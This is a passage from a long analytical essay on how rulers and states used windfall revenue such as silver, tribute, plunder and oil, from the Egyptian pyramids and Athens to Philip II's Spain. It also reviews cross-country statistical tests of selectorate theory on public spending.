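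The correlation also doesn't show which came first. A state needs roads and officials before it can tax distant villages, so public works may have made internal revenue possible. Blanton and Fargher could not measure how willingly people paid, and their scores for people's ability to leave were hard to interpret. Both are important steps in Levi's mechanism. A later article, *Collective action, premodern good government, and the transformation from subaltern to politically engaged citizenry* (Blanton and Fargher-Navarro 2024), used rebellions and other confrontations as a substitute and found more of them in the more autocratic states. That fits Levi's account, but people rebel against harsh rulers for many reasons besides tax.

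The motive is easier to see in Han China, which was not in the sample. Its officials bought grain above the market price to protect small farmers, and sold it cheaply from public granaries when supplies ran short. *Food, markets, and governance* (Blanton and Feinman, 2025) links this policy to the treasury's dependence on small farmers, because large landowners often avoided their share of tax and could drive their smaller neighbours into tenancy. The emperors also remembered that popular protest had helped bring down the previous dynasty, so fear of revolt may have mattered as much as revenue.

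### Measuring power from ruins

Many ancient states left no useful texts, so *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index of autocracy that archaeologists can also apply to ruins. The index runs from 0 to 6 and draws on questions such as whether the palace was more than five times the size of an average house, whether monuments celebrated a ruler, and whether ordinary people had somewhere to gather. A rectangular meeting room counts towards autocracy and a circular one counts against it.

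Across 40 observations of 31 places, external revenue accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in autocracy. Population accounted for only 11 per cent, which undermines the old assumption that large societies need strong rulers. Feinman and colleagues found that larger states were slightly more autocratic, whereas Blanton and Fargher-Navarro found that they tended to have more collective government. These results may differ because the studies used different samples.

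The result supports one part of Levi's argument, that external revenue goes with concentrated power, but it does not measure what rulers bought. The 40 observations also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because 13 of them come from four places and seven from Rome alone. The co-authors scored the places they knew best and revised the criteria after trying them out. When evidence for a question was missing, they averaged the remaining answers, so two cities' scores may rest on different kinds of evidence. The buildings of the powerful also survive better than those of the poor. Other specialists reviewed the scores for consistency, but they knew the theory too. The scores would be more convincing if the scorers had not known where each state's revenue came from.

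### How Egypt paid for the pyramids

The kings of Egypt's Fourth Dynasty, who built their pyramids about 4,500 years ago, paid for them from a regular farm surplus rather than a windfall. The Nile flood renewed this surplus each year, and officials collected it as grain, animals and labour. The pyramids are therefore evidence of how powerful rulers spent ordinary income.

The pyramids are hard to fit into Blanton and Fargher's scheme, which covers Egypt only from a period a thousand years later. Taxes on villages would count as internal revenue and produce from royal estates as external, and the Fourth Dynasty used both. If most of the surplus came from villages, the pyramids are a problem for Levi's argument, because a state that depended on taxing its farmers spent much of that revenue on a tomb for the king.

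The Greek historian Herodotus heard that 100,000 workers had taken 20 years to build the largest pyramid, King Khufu's, some 2,000 years before his time. Hawass and Lehner (1997) report in *Builders of the Pyramids* that recent estimates are closer to 20,000 workers. Over 20 years, that is 400,000 worker-years rather than two million.

Lehner's team has excavated the town that housed builders of King Menkaure's pyramid, the third at Giza. Smithsonian Magazine described the likely workforce as a few thousand skilled, well-paid craftsmen and a larger body of labourers, rather than the slaves of popular legend. Farmers probably came in rotation, many of them while their fields were flooded. Officials divided the workers into crews of about 2,000, gangs of 1,000 (one called itself the Drunkards of Menkaure) and smaller units down to about 20 men.

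Feeding the builders at Giza was a large undertaking. Live Science's *Giza Secret Revealed* reports an estimate that the town's 10,000 or so workers ate more than 4,000 pounds of meat a day. Rawi Publishing's *Feeding the Forces* uses bones from the site to calculate a yearly supply of 5,110 cattle and 15,220 sheep and goats. The herds would have needed 5 per cent of the land in the Nile Delta, and the herders and their families would have numbered about 20,000, or 2 per cent of Egypt's population. These figures extrapolate a long way from a partly excavated town, but they suggest that supplying the builders may have occupied as many people as the building did. The good food doesn't show that the labourers were volunteers, since conscripts also work better when they are well fed.

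All this required officials who could count herds, found settlements and move supplies by boat. The oldest known inscribed papyri, from Wadi al-Jarf on the Red Sea coast, include a logbook in which an official named Merer recorded his crew's trips carrying limestone for Khufu's pyramid. Egypt already had scribes, royal taxes and regular cattle counts before the Fourth Dynasty, so the building programme more likely enlarged an existing administration than created one. This counts against the physicist Kurt Mendelssohn's 1974 argument that the real purpose of the pyramids was to create a centralised state and the tombs were almost incidental.

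### Why the pyramids shrank

Menkaure's pyramid has only about a tenth of the volume of Khufu's, but the labour required fell by less than that because his builders covered the lower part in granite from Aswan, some 800 kilometres to the south. The kings of the next two dynasties also built small pyramids, often with cores of rough stone. Egyptologists have offered several reasons for the smaller size. Kings gave away land to temples and officials, which may have reduced their income. They also put more resources into carved reliefs and temples to the sun god.

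Poverty alone cannot explain the size of the later pyramids. Most kings of the Sixth Dynasty planned pyramids about 52 metres high, whether they reigned for less than ten years or, like Pepi II, for perhaps more than sixty. They seem to have followed a convention rather than each building as much as he could afford.

Fourth Dynasty kings gave many of the top posts to relatives. Their successors appointed more men from outside the family, and the tombs of high officials became larger and richer. This would fit selectorate theory, in which a king who relies on more people outside his family must pay more supporters and has less left for himself. But officials may instead have been taking wealth the king could no longer protect, and the archaeological evidence does not show which happened.

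### Power, religion, work or cooperation

The archaeologist Bruce Trigger argued in 1990 that monuments display power because they use far more labour than any practical purpose requires. A king who can put 20,000 people to work on a tomb can presumably also raise an army, and every visitor can see that. This explains why Khufu built such a tall pyramid, but it explains less well why later kings built smaller ones while still ruling the whole country.

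Religion may better explain the form of the pyramids. Egyptians believed that the dead king joined the gods and that his cult helped keep the world in order. Someone who believed this could regard a pyramid as a public good. Blanton and Fargher count temple endowments as public goods partly because they provide spiritual benefits. But the court and its priests taught this belief and also gained from it. Historians cannot tell from the pyramids how many farmers would have contributed willingly.

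Another theory is that states built monuments to give people work. The economist John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1936 that pyramid-building had helped make ancient Egypt rich. Farmers worked on the pyramids during the flood, when their fields were under water, which fits this idea. But a relief programme should grow when harvests fail, and the timing of pyramid-building instead followed the reigns of kings, each of whom began his own. The skilled craftsmen also worked all year. Employment was probably a side effect that made the burden of construction easier to bear.

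All three explanations so far depend on a king, but some large monuments may have been built without one. More than 3,000 years ago, hunter-gatherers at Poverty Point, in what is now Louisiana, built an earthen mound with roughly the volume of Menkaure's pyramid. Archaeologists have found no palace or royal tomb there. The work was lighter because earth is much easier to move than stone, but the mound shows that people could organise construction on this scale without a state.

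Cities provide closer comparisons. Feinman and colleagues place Teotihuacan and Monte Albán in Mexico, and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley, among the more collectively governed places in their sample. Teotihuacan's Pyramid of the Sun has several times the volume of Menkaure's pyramid. Monte Albán kept a fairly collective government for more than a thousand years. Mohenjo-daro had a large public bath but no obvious palace. *Study reveals declining inequality in Bronze Age city of Mohenjo-daro* (Milligan, 2026) describes research suggesting that inequality fell as the city developed.

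Teotihuacan is the most disputed of the three. Some archaeologists think that powerful kings ruled when its great pyramids were built and that shared government came later. Its people sacrificed some 200 victims at one of the pyramids, so the government was violent even if power was shared.

*Cooperation, Collective Action, and the Archaeology of Large-Scale Societies* (Carballo and Feinman 2016) describes irrigation systems that local groups managed themselves, including some on the Andean coast under Inca rule. Here too, scholars once thought that large systems required despots. An emperor did not necessarily pay for a canal found inside his empire, and crediting him with one he didn't pay for would overstate his generosity.

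### Can monument size measure power?

A large monument shows that someone could organise a lot of labour, but not whether it was a king, a council or a group of neighbourhoods. Its size also depends on the population and how long the work lasted. Suppose a town of 10,000 people puts 500 of them, or 5 per cent, to work on a temple for ten years. Khufu's 20,000 workers were only about 2 per cent of a population of one million, but the temple takes 5,000 years of work, an eightieth of the pyramid's total. Ranking the two governments by the size of their monuments would wrongly suggest that Khufu demanded far more of his people.

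Monuments to rulers raise a state's score on the autocracy index, so using the index to show that autocrats build such monuments would be circular. A fair test would measure power from other evidence, such as written records of who made decisions, and compare it with the share of a population's labour that went into monuments.

A building's use is more informative than its size. ProSocial World's *Cooperation and Collective Action in Deep Time and the Archaeological Record* (2026) contrasts palaces and rich tombs, which served a few people, with plazas and council houses, which served many. The Muscogee of the south-eastern United States built round council houses, some big enough for hundreds of people, with benches along the walls so that people could see one another as they debated. Khufu's burial chamber was meant for one person, while the main ritual platform in the Aztec capital measured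 340 by 360 metres and could hold at least 8,000.

Even public access doesn't prove that a democracy built a monument, because an autocrat can invite crowds to impress them. A democracy built the Parthenon and emperors built the Colosseum, but an archaeologist with no texts would struggle to tell from the size of the ruins which one the democracy built.

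## Silver and conquest wealth in Athens, Rome and Habsburg Spain

Written records from Athens, Rome and Habsburg Spain make it possible to trace part of each state's windfall from its source to its use. Athens found silver in the 480s BC and later collected tribute from its allies. Rome plundered its neighbours, first as a republic and then under emperors. Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, taxed silver from the Americas. Thousands of Athenian citizens could vote on spending. Philip answered to no voters, but he needed an assembly's consent for many of his taxes.

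### The Athenian silver strike

The silver came from Laurion, a mining district in the hills south-east of Athens. Herodotus, writing about fifty years later in his *Histories*, reports that the Athenians planned to share out the money at ten drachmas each, much as Alaska now pays its residents a dividend from oil. Ten drachmas was perhaps two weeks' pay for a skilled workman. The politician Themistocles persuaded them to build 200 warships instead, for a war with the neighbouring island of Aegina. A few years later the fleet helped defeat a Persian invasion.

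The *Athenian Constitution*, by Aristotle or possibly one of his pupils, gives a stranger version. The state had made a profit of 100 talents (a talent was 6,000 drachmas), and Themistocles refused to say what he wanted it for. He proposed lending one talent to each of the hundred richest Athenians. If the people liked the result, the state would bear the cost; if not, the borrowers would repay the money. Each borrower built a trireme, a warship with about 170 rowers.

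These figures don't agree. According to a commentary on Herodotus in the digital library Perseids, ten drachmas each for 30,000 citizens comes to only 50 talents, far too little for 200 ships. A hundred talents at one talent a ship would pay for 100 ships, the number Plutarch gives in his much later life of Themistocles, also in Perseids. Herodotus may have credited the silver with the whole fleet that Athens had by the time of the invasion. All three writers agree that the Athenians gave up a cash payment to build ships, so the decision is much more certain than the amounts.

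The Athenians also faced an unusually direct choice between private payments and a public good, and they chose the public good, as selectorate theory predicts for a large coalition. But Plutarch adds that they were used to dividing the mine revenue among themselves, so the same kind of voters had chosen cash before. Persia was too far away to frighten them, and Themistocles seems to have changed their minds by appealing to their jealousy of Aegina, whose ships controlled the sea.

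The island of Siphnos shows the risk of paying a windfall out to citizens. According to Herodotus, its people divided the yearly output of their silver mines among themselves. Around 524 BC, raiders from Samos defeated them and extorted 100 talents, the same sum that Athens supposedly spent on ships. In *Mining Money in Late Archaic Athens*, Davis uses the episode to show how much smaller the Siphnian mines were than those of Athens, which the playwright Aeschylus called "a fountain of silver".

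The 30,000 voters were a minority of the people living around Athens. Women, resident foreigners and slaves had no vote, and slaves did most of the digging at Laurion.

### Who paid for the Acropolis

After the Persians withdrew, Athens led a league of Greek cities that contributed ships or money to continue the war. Plutarch's life of Aristides, in the 1914 translation on Perseids, puts the first assessment at 460 talents a year and cites the historian Thucydides for 600 talents by 431 BC. If Athens had divided 600 talents among perhaps 50,000 citizens, each would have received 72 drachmas every year, about seven times the payment they had given up at Laurion.

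In 454 BC the Athenians moved the Delian League's treasury to their own city. Seven years later, led by Pericles, they began the Parthenon. Plutarch reports that opponents complained Athens was dressing itself up with money the Greeks had given for war. Pericles replied that Athens owed its allies no account as long as it defended them, and that construction provided wages for citizens who were not serving in the forces.

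It is uncertain how much of the tribute went into the buildings. The Athenians carved their building accounts on stone, but only fragments survive. These list several sources of money, including a sixtieth of the tribute, which Athens set aside each year for Athena. A sixtieth of 600 talents is only 10 talents a year, while modern estimates of the temple's cost start at nearly 500. But Thucydides has Pericles say that a reserve of 9,700 talents had fallen to 6,000 because of the buildings and a siege, and much of that reserve probably came from the allies. As with Russia's oil revenue, even complete accounts would not settle the question, because tribute spent on the fleet would have freed the city's own taxes for temples.

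The Parthenon was a public good for Athenians, any of whom could enjoy the temple and its festivals. Across the league as a whole it was closer to a club good, because a taxpayer on the island of Naxos got little from it. The allies were outside the selectorate, so no Athenian politician needed their support. They did receive protection from Persia, but Athens used force against cities that tried to leave, including Naxos.

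Plutarch says popular leaders after Pericles raised the tribute to 1,300 talents and spent it on entertainments, statues and sanctuaries. The increase is credible, because a damaged decree of 425 BC appears to set the total above 1,460 talents, though Athens may not have collected it all. Plutarch's explanation for the increase is less credible, because he wrote five centuries later and disliked popular leaders, and Athens was fighting a long and expensive war with Sparta at the time.

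### Roman spoils under the republic

Roman citizens once paid for wars through the *tributum*, a levy on property. In 167 BC the general Aemilius Paullus brought home the treasure of the Macedonian kings, and the state stopped collecting the levy for more than a century. Livy quotes a value of 120 million sesterces for the treasure but thinks the figure too low, while Pliny the Elder gives 300 million.

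Even 300 million could not have replaced a tax for that long. The plunder may have prompted the tax cut, but Rome could sustain it because it had regular income from conquered peoples. Macedonia had to send Rome 100 talents a year, and the silver mines Rome had seized in Spain yielded far more. The historian Polybius put the state's income from the mines around New Carthage at 25,000 drachmas a day, or about 1,500 talents a year.

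Because the levy was on property, ending it helped large landowners most and did nothing for citizens who owned none. Wealthy men's votes also counted for more in the assembly that elected Rome's senior magistrates. The relief therefore went mainly to the people whose support mattered most, as selectorate theory predicts.

Paullus's soldiers did less well. Each infantryman received 400 sesterces, and the men were so annoyed that they nearly voted to deny him a triumph, the victory parade through Rome. Later generals took more care to satisfy their troops, and in 61 BC Pompey gave each of his soldiers 6,000 sesterces, fifteen times as much. By then, a commander with a loyal army could threaten the republic.

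### What the emperors did with the spoils

Augustus, the first emperor, came to power through civil war and seized the treasury of Egypt in 30 BC. In the *Res Gestae*, a list of his achievements and gifts written for display at his tomb, he says that in 29 BC he used spoils to give 1,000 sesterces to each of about 120,000 veterans (about 120 million in total) and 400 to each of at least 250,000 citizens in Rome (at least 100 million). He valued the offerings he placed in temples from spoils at another 100 million. He also built a forum but did not give its cost.

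Over his whole career, his spending favoured soldiers much more. He listed 860 million sesterces for land to settle veterans on and 400 million for discharge payments. Including the gift of 29 BC, soldiers received nearly 1.4 billion, while his cash gifts to ordinary residents of the capital add up to about 500 million. Some of this money came from inheritances and his own estates rather than plunder. No independent accounts survive to check his figures, and the list leaves out what he kept.

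A century later, the emperor Vespasian had less to spend. He came to power in AD 69 after a civil war. Nero's extravagance and a great fire had already ruined the empire's finances, according to *Financing the Colosseum* (Feldman, 2001). In AD 70 Vespasian's son Titus captured Jerusalem and looted its temple. The family then built the Colosseum, which held about 50,000 spectators, on the site of a lake in Nero's palace grounds.

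The evidence that plunder paid for the Colosseum comes from one block of marble. Its original inscription had metal letters, which were gone by the time a fifth-century official reused the stone to commemorate repairs. The scholar Géza Alföldy reconstructed the text from the small holes where pegs had held the letters. Army of Roman Palestine's *Dedication of the Colosseum* translates it as an order for "a new amphitheatre to be made from spoils". *Imperial dedication of the Flavian amphitheatre* notes that Silvia Orlandi doubts the last words and thinks the verb may have been "dedicated", but this would not change the reference to spoils.

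The Jewish War is by far the most likely source of the spoils, because it gave Vespasian and Titus their triumph shortly before building began. However, the inscription doesn't name a war, and no ancient writer who mentions the construction connects it with loot from Judaea. Nobody knows what the Colosseum cost or whether the spoils covered all of it. *Connecting the Dots*, in Biblical Archaeology Review, explains how Titus claimed the credit after his father's death. He had two letters of the inscription moved to make room for a T, which turned Vespasian's dedication into his own.

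The republic had also built public works. In 144 BC, two years after Roman armies sacked Carthage and Corinth, the Senate commissioned an aqueduct, for which a later Roman official recorded a grant of 180 million sesterces. Public works continued under one-man rule. The clearer change was in payments to soldiers, who had become the group most able to remove a ruler.

### How much silver reached Philip II

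Private entrepreneurs ran the silver mines of Spanish America, and the Crown took a fifth of what they produced. At Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, they relied partly on Andean villagers whom the colonial government forced to work. *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* (Drelichman and Voth, 2008) estimates that silver supplied about 15 per cent of the Crown's revenue in the third quarter of the sixteenth century and later 20 to 25 per cent, with a peak of 29 per cent in 1587–89. That peak was only slightly above the share of revenue that Norway drew from oil and gas in the early 2000s, and far below Saudi Arabia's 82 per cent.

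Philip was therefore funded mainly by taxes, though he also had a large extra income. His use of revenue is better documented than any earlier ruler's because *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II* (Drelichman and Voth, 2010) reconstructs yearly accounts for Castile, the dominant Spanish kingdom. The reconstruction combines every clause of 416 surviving loan contracts with records of taxes and military campaigns.

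| Share of Crown revenue (%) | 1566–74 | 1575–84 | 1585–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 65.8 | 38.6 | 72.4 |
| Debt service | 60.4 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Everything else | 10.4 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Surplus or deficit | −36.6 | +9.9 | −28.2 |

War cost about 145 million ducats over the whole period, and more than half of that went to the army fighting the Dutch revolt. Applying the silver shares to the revenue figures suggests that Philip's Crown received roughly 50 million ducats in silver, about a third of what the wars cost.

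The estimates for war and borrowing come from documents. Drelichman and Voth calculated "everything else" as the amount left over when they balanced the accounts, and they assumed that it stayed constant after adjusting for inflation. The figure can therefore show that civilian spending was small, but not how it changed from year to year.

### The Escorial

The Escorial, near Madrid, is the best-known product of Philip's wealth. He began it in 1563 as a tomb for his father, and it grew to include a palace and a monastery (Smarthistory, *El Escorial, Spain*). Many Spaniards blamed it for their taxes. José de Sigüenza, a monk there, published its costs to prove them wrong, and *Consideraciones sobre el costo del Monasterio de El Escorial* (Bringu, 1963) reproduces his figures. The building cost 5,260,560 ducats, or nearly six million with its silver, fabrics and other furnishings. The full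 total averages about 160,000 ducats a year over 38 years.

Sigüenza compared this with a royal income of more than 12 million ducats, of which he thought five million was free for "wars, buildings or whatever they wished". Bringu objects that much of that money was already committed to interest on the Crown's debts. The income figure also fits only the end of the reign. The Escorial took about 2 per cent of the average revenue in Drelichman and Voth's accounts. Sigüenza was right that it could not explain the tax burden, since the wars cost about 24 times as much.

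In 2008 Drelichman and Voth wrote that the Crown spent "enormous sums" on the Escorial. Their later accounts suggest that the sums were not enormous compared with spending on war, though they were a large part of the small civilian budget. At 160,000 ducats a year, the building would have been roughly a quarter of the Crown's spending on everything except war and debt.

The Escorial's workers, about a thousand of them, had paid holidays, a doctor and half pay when they were ill. But the building's main purpose was to house the royal family, its dead and the monks who prayed for them, so it was an elite project even though it employed many local people.

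### Was Philip reckless?

Philip stopped payments to his bankers four times, in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. Historians have usually treated these defaults as proof that he spent far beyond his means. Fernand Braudel thought that only irrational bankers would have kept lending to him.

Drelichman and Voth disagree. They compare the Crown's primary surplus, which is revenue minus all spending except debt service, with the surplus it needed to stop debt growing faster than revenue. If *d* is debt as a multiple of revenue, *r* the interest rate and *g* the growth rate of revenue, the required surplus, as a share of revenue, is

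d × (r − g) / (1 + g).

Philip had debts of about six times revenue, interest of 9.4 per cent and growth of 3.4 per cent, so he needed a surplus of about 35 per cent of revenue to stop his debt from rising relative to revenue. He averaged 31.5 per cent, a shortfall Drelichman and Voth consider minor, and debt was no higher relative to revenue in the last decade than in the first. They conclude that Philip was sometimes short of cash but not insolvent. Silver shipments had dipped before three of the defaults. *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* adds that the value and due dates of hundreds of his loans depended on events such as the arrival of a silver fleet, so his bankers knew the risk they were taking.

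The accounts are strong evidence against Braudel's view of the bankers, but weaker evidence that Philip's finances were healthy at the end. In a 2007 version of the study, Voth and Drelichman judged that his position deteriorated permanently after 1588, when his invasion fleet, the Armada, failed to conquer England. The 2010 article calls the deterioration mild. Outfitting the fleet cost about 10 million ducats, which the article equates with two years' revenue, although by its own accounts it was close to one year's. Solvency also depended on higher taxes, and a king can be a good risk for his bankers because his subjects are paying for wars they did not choose.

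### Silver and the Cortes

Castile had an assembly, the Cortes, in which 18 cities had to approve the main taxes. These taxes brought in 43 per cent of Crown revenue. A king who wanted more money for war would normally have had to offer the cities something in return, such as control over how he spent it. Drelichman and Voth argue that silver let Philip avoid this bargain, even though it never covered more than a third of his revenue.

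Silver did this by letting Philip borrow before he had to bargain with the Cortes. Genoese bankers gave him short-term loans because they expected the silver fleets to bring in enough cash to repay much of the money. These loans did not need the Cortes's consent, and he spent them on war. When the debts became unmanageable, he stopped paying and asked the Cortes for higher taxes. By then a refusal could mean military disaster, and it would also hurt wealthy townspeople who had bought the Crown's long-term bonds.

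In the 1570s Philip asked the Cortes to triple the sales tax. The cities stalled, and in September 1575 he suspended payments to his bankers. Unpaid soldiers in the Netherlands sacked the loyal city of Antwerp the following year. The Cortes agreed to double the tax and gained few concessions. The cities yielded after the sack in the 2008 account, which suggests that the crisis forced them to agree. The 2010 article places a compromise in 1575, just too late to prevent the default, but later refers to a tax increase in 1576. If the cities agreed before the sack, the argument that the crisis forced them is weaker.

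After the Armada, Philip needed the cities again. They granted new taxes on food and drink, the *millones*, but attached conditions and won some control over the money. The Crown still had to persuade them, and in 1597 the royal governor of Burgos printed a pamphlet urging the city's councillors to support the tax (Torrijos Castrillejo 2022, *Propaganda, fiscalidad y teología*). The cities' control was weak in practice, and from the 1620s the king filled the supervising commission with his own men. After 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies.

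Silver clearly made large loans easier to get, but the evidence that it caused the decline of the Cortes is weaker. French kings had no silver mines, yet they governed without their national assembly from 1614 to 1789. The Cortes also continued to decline after silver revenue fell. Silver may have strengthened the Crown at a decisive moment, or it may only have hastened a change that would have happened anyway.

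### War, building and citizens compared

| Windfall | War and soldiers | Building | Citizens | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurion silver, 480s BC | Probably most or all of 100 talents | None recorded | Ten drachmas each, proposed but not paid | The decision is firm, the sums are not |
| Athenian tribute, 431 BC | Fleet, share unknown | Acropolis, share unknown | Wages and festivals | 600 talents a year is fairly firm |
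| Macedonian spoils, 167 BC | 400 sesterces for each infantryman | Unknown | End of the property levy | The tax relief is firm, the size of the treasure is not |
| Augustus' spoils | 120 million sesterces | A forum, cost unknown, and 100 million in temple offerings | 100 million sesterces | His own claims |
| Spoils under Vespasian | Unknown | Colosseum, cost unknown | Free entertainment | One reconstructed inscription |
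| Spain, all revenue, 1566–96 | About 60 per cent | About 2 per cent on the Escorial | No general payments, but interest to bondholders | War and debt are firm, other spending is a remainder |

Democratic Athens and royal Spain both spent their silver on war, so a broad coalition did not make a state peaceful. The breadth of the coalition had more effect on who received the other benefits. Athenian voters got wages and festivals. Augustus favoured veterans but still paid hundreds of thousands of civilians. In Castile the largest payments outside the war budget went to lenders. About 40 per cent of revenue went to holders of the Crown's long-term bonds, many of them nobles and prosperous townspeople. These payments gave a privileged group a reason to accept higher taxes on everyone else, though they were also a return on money the bondholders had lent.

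None of these governments spent much on the people who supplied the windfall, such as the slaves at Laurion, the Judaeans and the villagers at Potosí. These people could not hope to join the coalition, so its size made little difference to them.

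## Cross-country statistics on regimes, oil revenue and public spending

Ancient and early modern records allow only a few comparisons, and much about the sums is guesswork. Since the early 1970s, however, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has collected governments' accounts under headings such as defence, health and education, so researchers can compare more than a hundred countries and follow each one as its income rises and falls. Some have tested whether governments with larger winning coalitions provide more public goods, and others have looked at how budgets change when resource money arrives.

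### Measuring the winning coalition

Nobody can count the people whose support keeps a dictator in office, so the founders of selectorate theory estimated the size of this coalition, W, from published ratings of political institutions. Most of the ratings came from Polity, a dataset that also gives each country an overall score from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). A country earned one point for each of four conditions: soldiers did not run it, its chief executive faced some competition for the post, the post was open to people outside a ruling family, and stable parties competed freely. W was the total divided by four, so it had five possible values from 0 to 1. The measure of the selectorate, S, had only three.

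On this scale, a ruler who needs ten generals and one who needs ten thousand party members can have the same W. The index therefore captures little of the variation among dictatorships, where the theory makes some of its most interesting predictions. It also cannot separate the number of supporters a leader must pay (W) from how easily she can replace them (W/S). *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two measures.

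W also correlates at about 0.8 with ordinary measures of democracy. Countries with a high W tend to have free newspapers, independent courts and high incomes, any of which could explain their better services. The theory's founders tried to rule this out with regressions, which estimate how an outcome changes with one factor while others stay constant. They reported that W predicted public goods better than democracy did.

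### A statistical error and the reply

When two factors overlap, an ordinary regression attributes the shared part to neither. The founders replaced each country's democracy score with its residual, the part that W and S could not predict. Clarke and Stone proved that this attributes everything W shares with democracy to W, exactly as leaving democracy out of the regression would. The founders had treated income the same way.

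National savings show how much this can matter. The original estimate was that going from the smallest coalition to the largest raised the savings rate by 12.64 points. That figure breaks down as

12.64 ≈ −2.58 + (1.01 × −7.74) + (3.69 × 6.24).

The first number on the right, −2.58, is the estimate when the regression properly includes democracy and income, and it is too small to distinguish from zero. The first bracket multiplies the rise in democracy that accompanies a larger coalition by the effect of democracy on savings. The second bracket does the same for the logarithm of GDP. It accounts for most of the original result, because countries with large coalitions tended to have higher incomes, and richer countries save more.

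The estimate for government spending changed from 2.32 points of GDP higher under the largest coalition to 4.47 points lower. Of the 70 results that Clarke and Stone re-estimated, 28 lost their statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times too high. A few results became stronger, including measles immunisation and the number of doctors.

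Whether the corrected figures are the right ones depends on how coalition size, democracy and income are related. If a large coalition produces the rest of democracy and makes a country richer, then controlling for democracy and income removes part of the coalition's effect. The theory's founders made a version of this argument to Clarke and Stone, saying that democracy was itself a result of coalition size. But in that case they had no reason to control for democracy, and they could not claim that a fair test had shown coalition size to matter more. The critique seriously weakens the claim that coalition size is what matters about democracy, but does much less to weaken the claim that democracies provide more public goods.

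Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method in their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), and ran new tests without residuals, controlling for elements of democracy that were not part of W, their measure of coalition size. Coalition size now had the predicted sign and was statistically significant for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of them.

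That is a strong result, but the 28 successes are not independent, because a country that vaccinates its children will usually also have lower infant mortality. The original book also counted civil liberties and political rights as public goods, which makes for a poor test because a country whose parties compete freely has these almost by definition. Vaccination is a better test, since a dictatorship could easily provide it.

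### Newer measures and a laboratory test

To measure coalitions better, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built W from the ratings of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which asks experts about many features of each country's politics. They compared how well the new W and eight common indicators of regime type predicted 30 policy outcomes. They tested which indicator fitted the data best, with a penalty for complexity, and whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. The new W generally did best, both among all regimes and within democracies and non-democracies separately.

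The result for non-democracies matters most, because the old index explained so little about them. But a better fit does not show that institutions improve public services. Experts who know that a country is well run may also rate its institutions more generously, which would strengthen the correlation between those ratings and public services.

*Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) uses ethnic groups to estimate W and S. W is the combined population share of the groups with a place in government, and S is the combined share of all groups that do not face political discrimination. W can therefore take any value from 0 to 100 per cent. This method overstates W if a president appoints one minister from a large group and ignores everyone else in it. A 2025 V-Dem policy brief describes direct estimates of which groups supported each regime,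 but the study behind it uses them to explain how long regimes last, not how they spend. It found that the diversity of a regime's supporters, as well as their number, matters for how long the regime lasts.

Time in office may also affect spending. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, January 2026) drops the assumption that a new leader immediately learns which supporters she likes. Instead, she learns slowly and replaces people as she goes. Fidel Castro, for example, appointed 21 ministers in 1959 and had removed six of them by the end of 1960. Early supporters know they may be replaced, so a new leader has to reward them well. Those who survive the reshuffles are safer and settle for less. The data fit this account, since public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays, in democracies as well as autocracies. An oil strike should then benefit the public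 more under a new ruler than under a long-serving one, though the effect of tenure is small compared with that of institutions.

These studies compare countries whose institutions grew out of their own histories, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Bausch (2015), in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, avoided this problem by assigning the rules in a laboratory experiment. Leaders played a game against another group, divided the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed a small one were more likely to pay particular people. The leaders with small coalitions also kept favouring their earlier supporters in later rounds and took more for themselves as time passed.

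Wealth, culture and history cannot explain these differences, because the experimenter chose the rule. The experiment is good evidence that the incentives work as the theory describes when people face them in a simple form. It is weaker evidence about real dictators, since no participant could arrest a rival, censor the press or go to prison after losing office.

Data on budgets support the theory less than data on services such as vaccination. In a 2004 study, Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that more democratic countries spent less on their armies but about the same on education and social programmes. This does not necessarily contradict the findings on health and literacy, because governments can get very different results from the same money.

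### What governments did with resource money

Even a proven link between coalition size and public services would not show how governments use windfalls. A democracy could pay for its hospitals with taxes and hand its oil revenue back to taxpayers.

*Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (Morrison, 2009) starts from models in which a dictatorship serves a rich minority and fears revolt by the poor, while a democracy serves the poorer majority and fears a coup by the rich. On these models, each regime should use non-tax revenue to placate the group it fears. Data from 1973 to 2001 supported this prediction, since non-tax revenue was associated with more social spending in dictatorships and with lower taxes on elites in democracies.

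The finding on dictatorships is compatible with selectorate theory, although it seems to favor the idea of mass co-optation. Under selectorate theory, public spending can also rise, because even a ruler with a small coalition puts a little of any lasting gain into public goods. A proper test would also have to measure the insiders' gains, which budgets seldom record.

Morrison defines non-tax revenue as everything a government spends beyond what it collects in tax. It averaged 27 per cent of government spending in a sample of 118 countries, but reached 77 per cent in oil-producing Bahrain and 84 per cent in Bhutan, which has no oil. The definition includes borrowing, so the figure for Japan was 28 per cent. Non-tax revenue had a correlation of only 0.18 with oil exports, so the results reflect much more than oil revenue.

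The definition creates two problems. It leaves out oil money that a government saves, because the calculation starts from spending. It also means that if a government borrows to pay for new pensions, social spending and non-tax revenue both rise, which could produce a link between them without any windfall. Morrison partly answers the second problem by showing that aid, income from state-owned companies and other non-tax revenue had similar effects when he separated them.

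In *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, Endrikat (2017) expected resource-dependent autocracies to spend more on soldiers, who protect the ruler, and less on schools, because educated people may demand a say in politics. He measured dependence by resource rents as a share of GDP, followed countries over time, and also used instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate the part of a difference between countries that has an outside cause.

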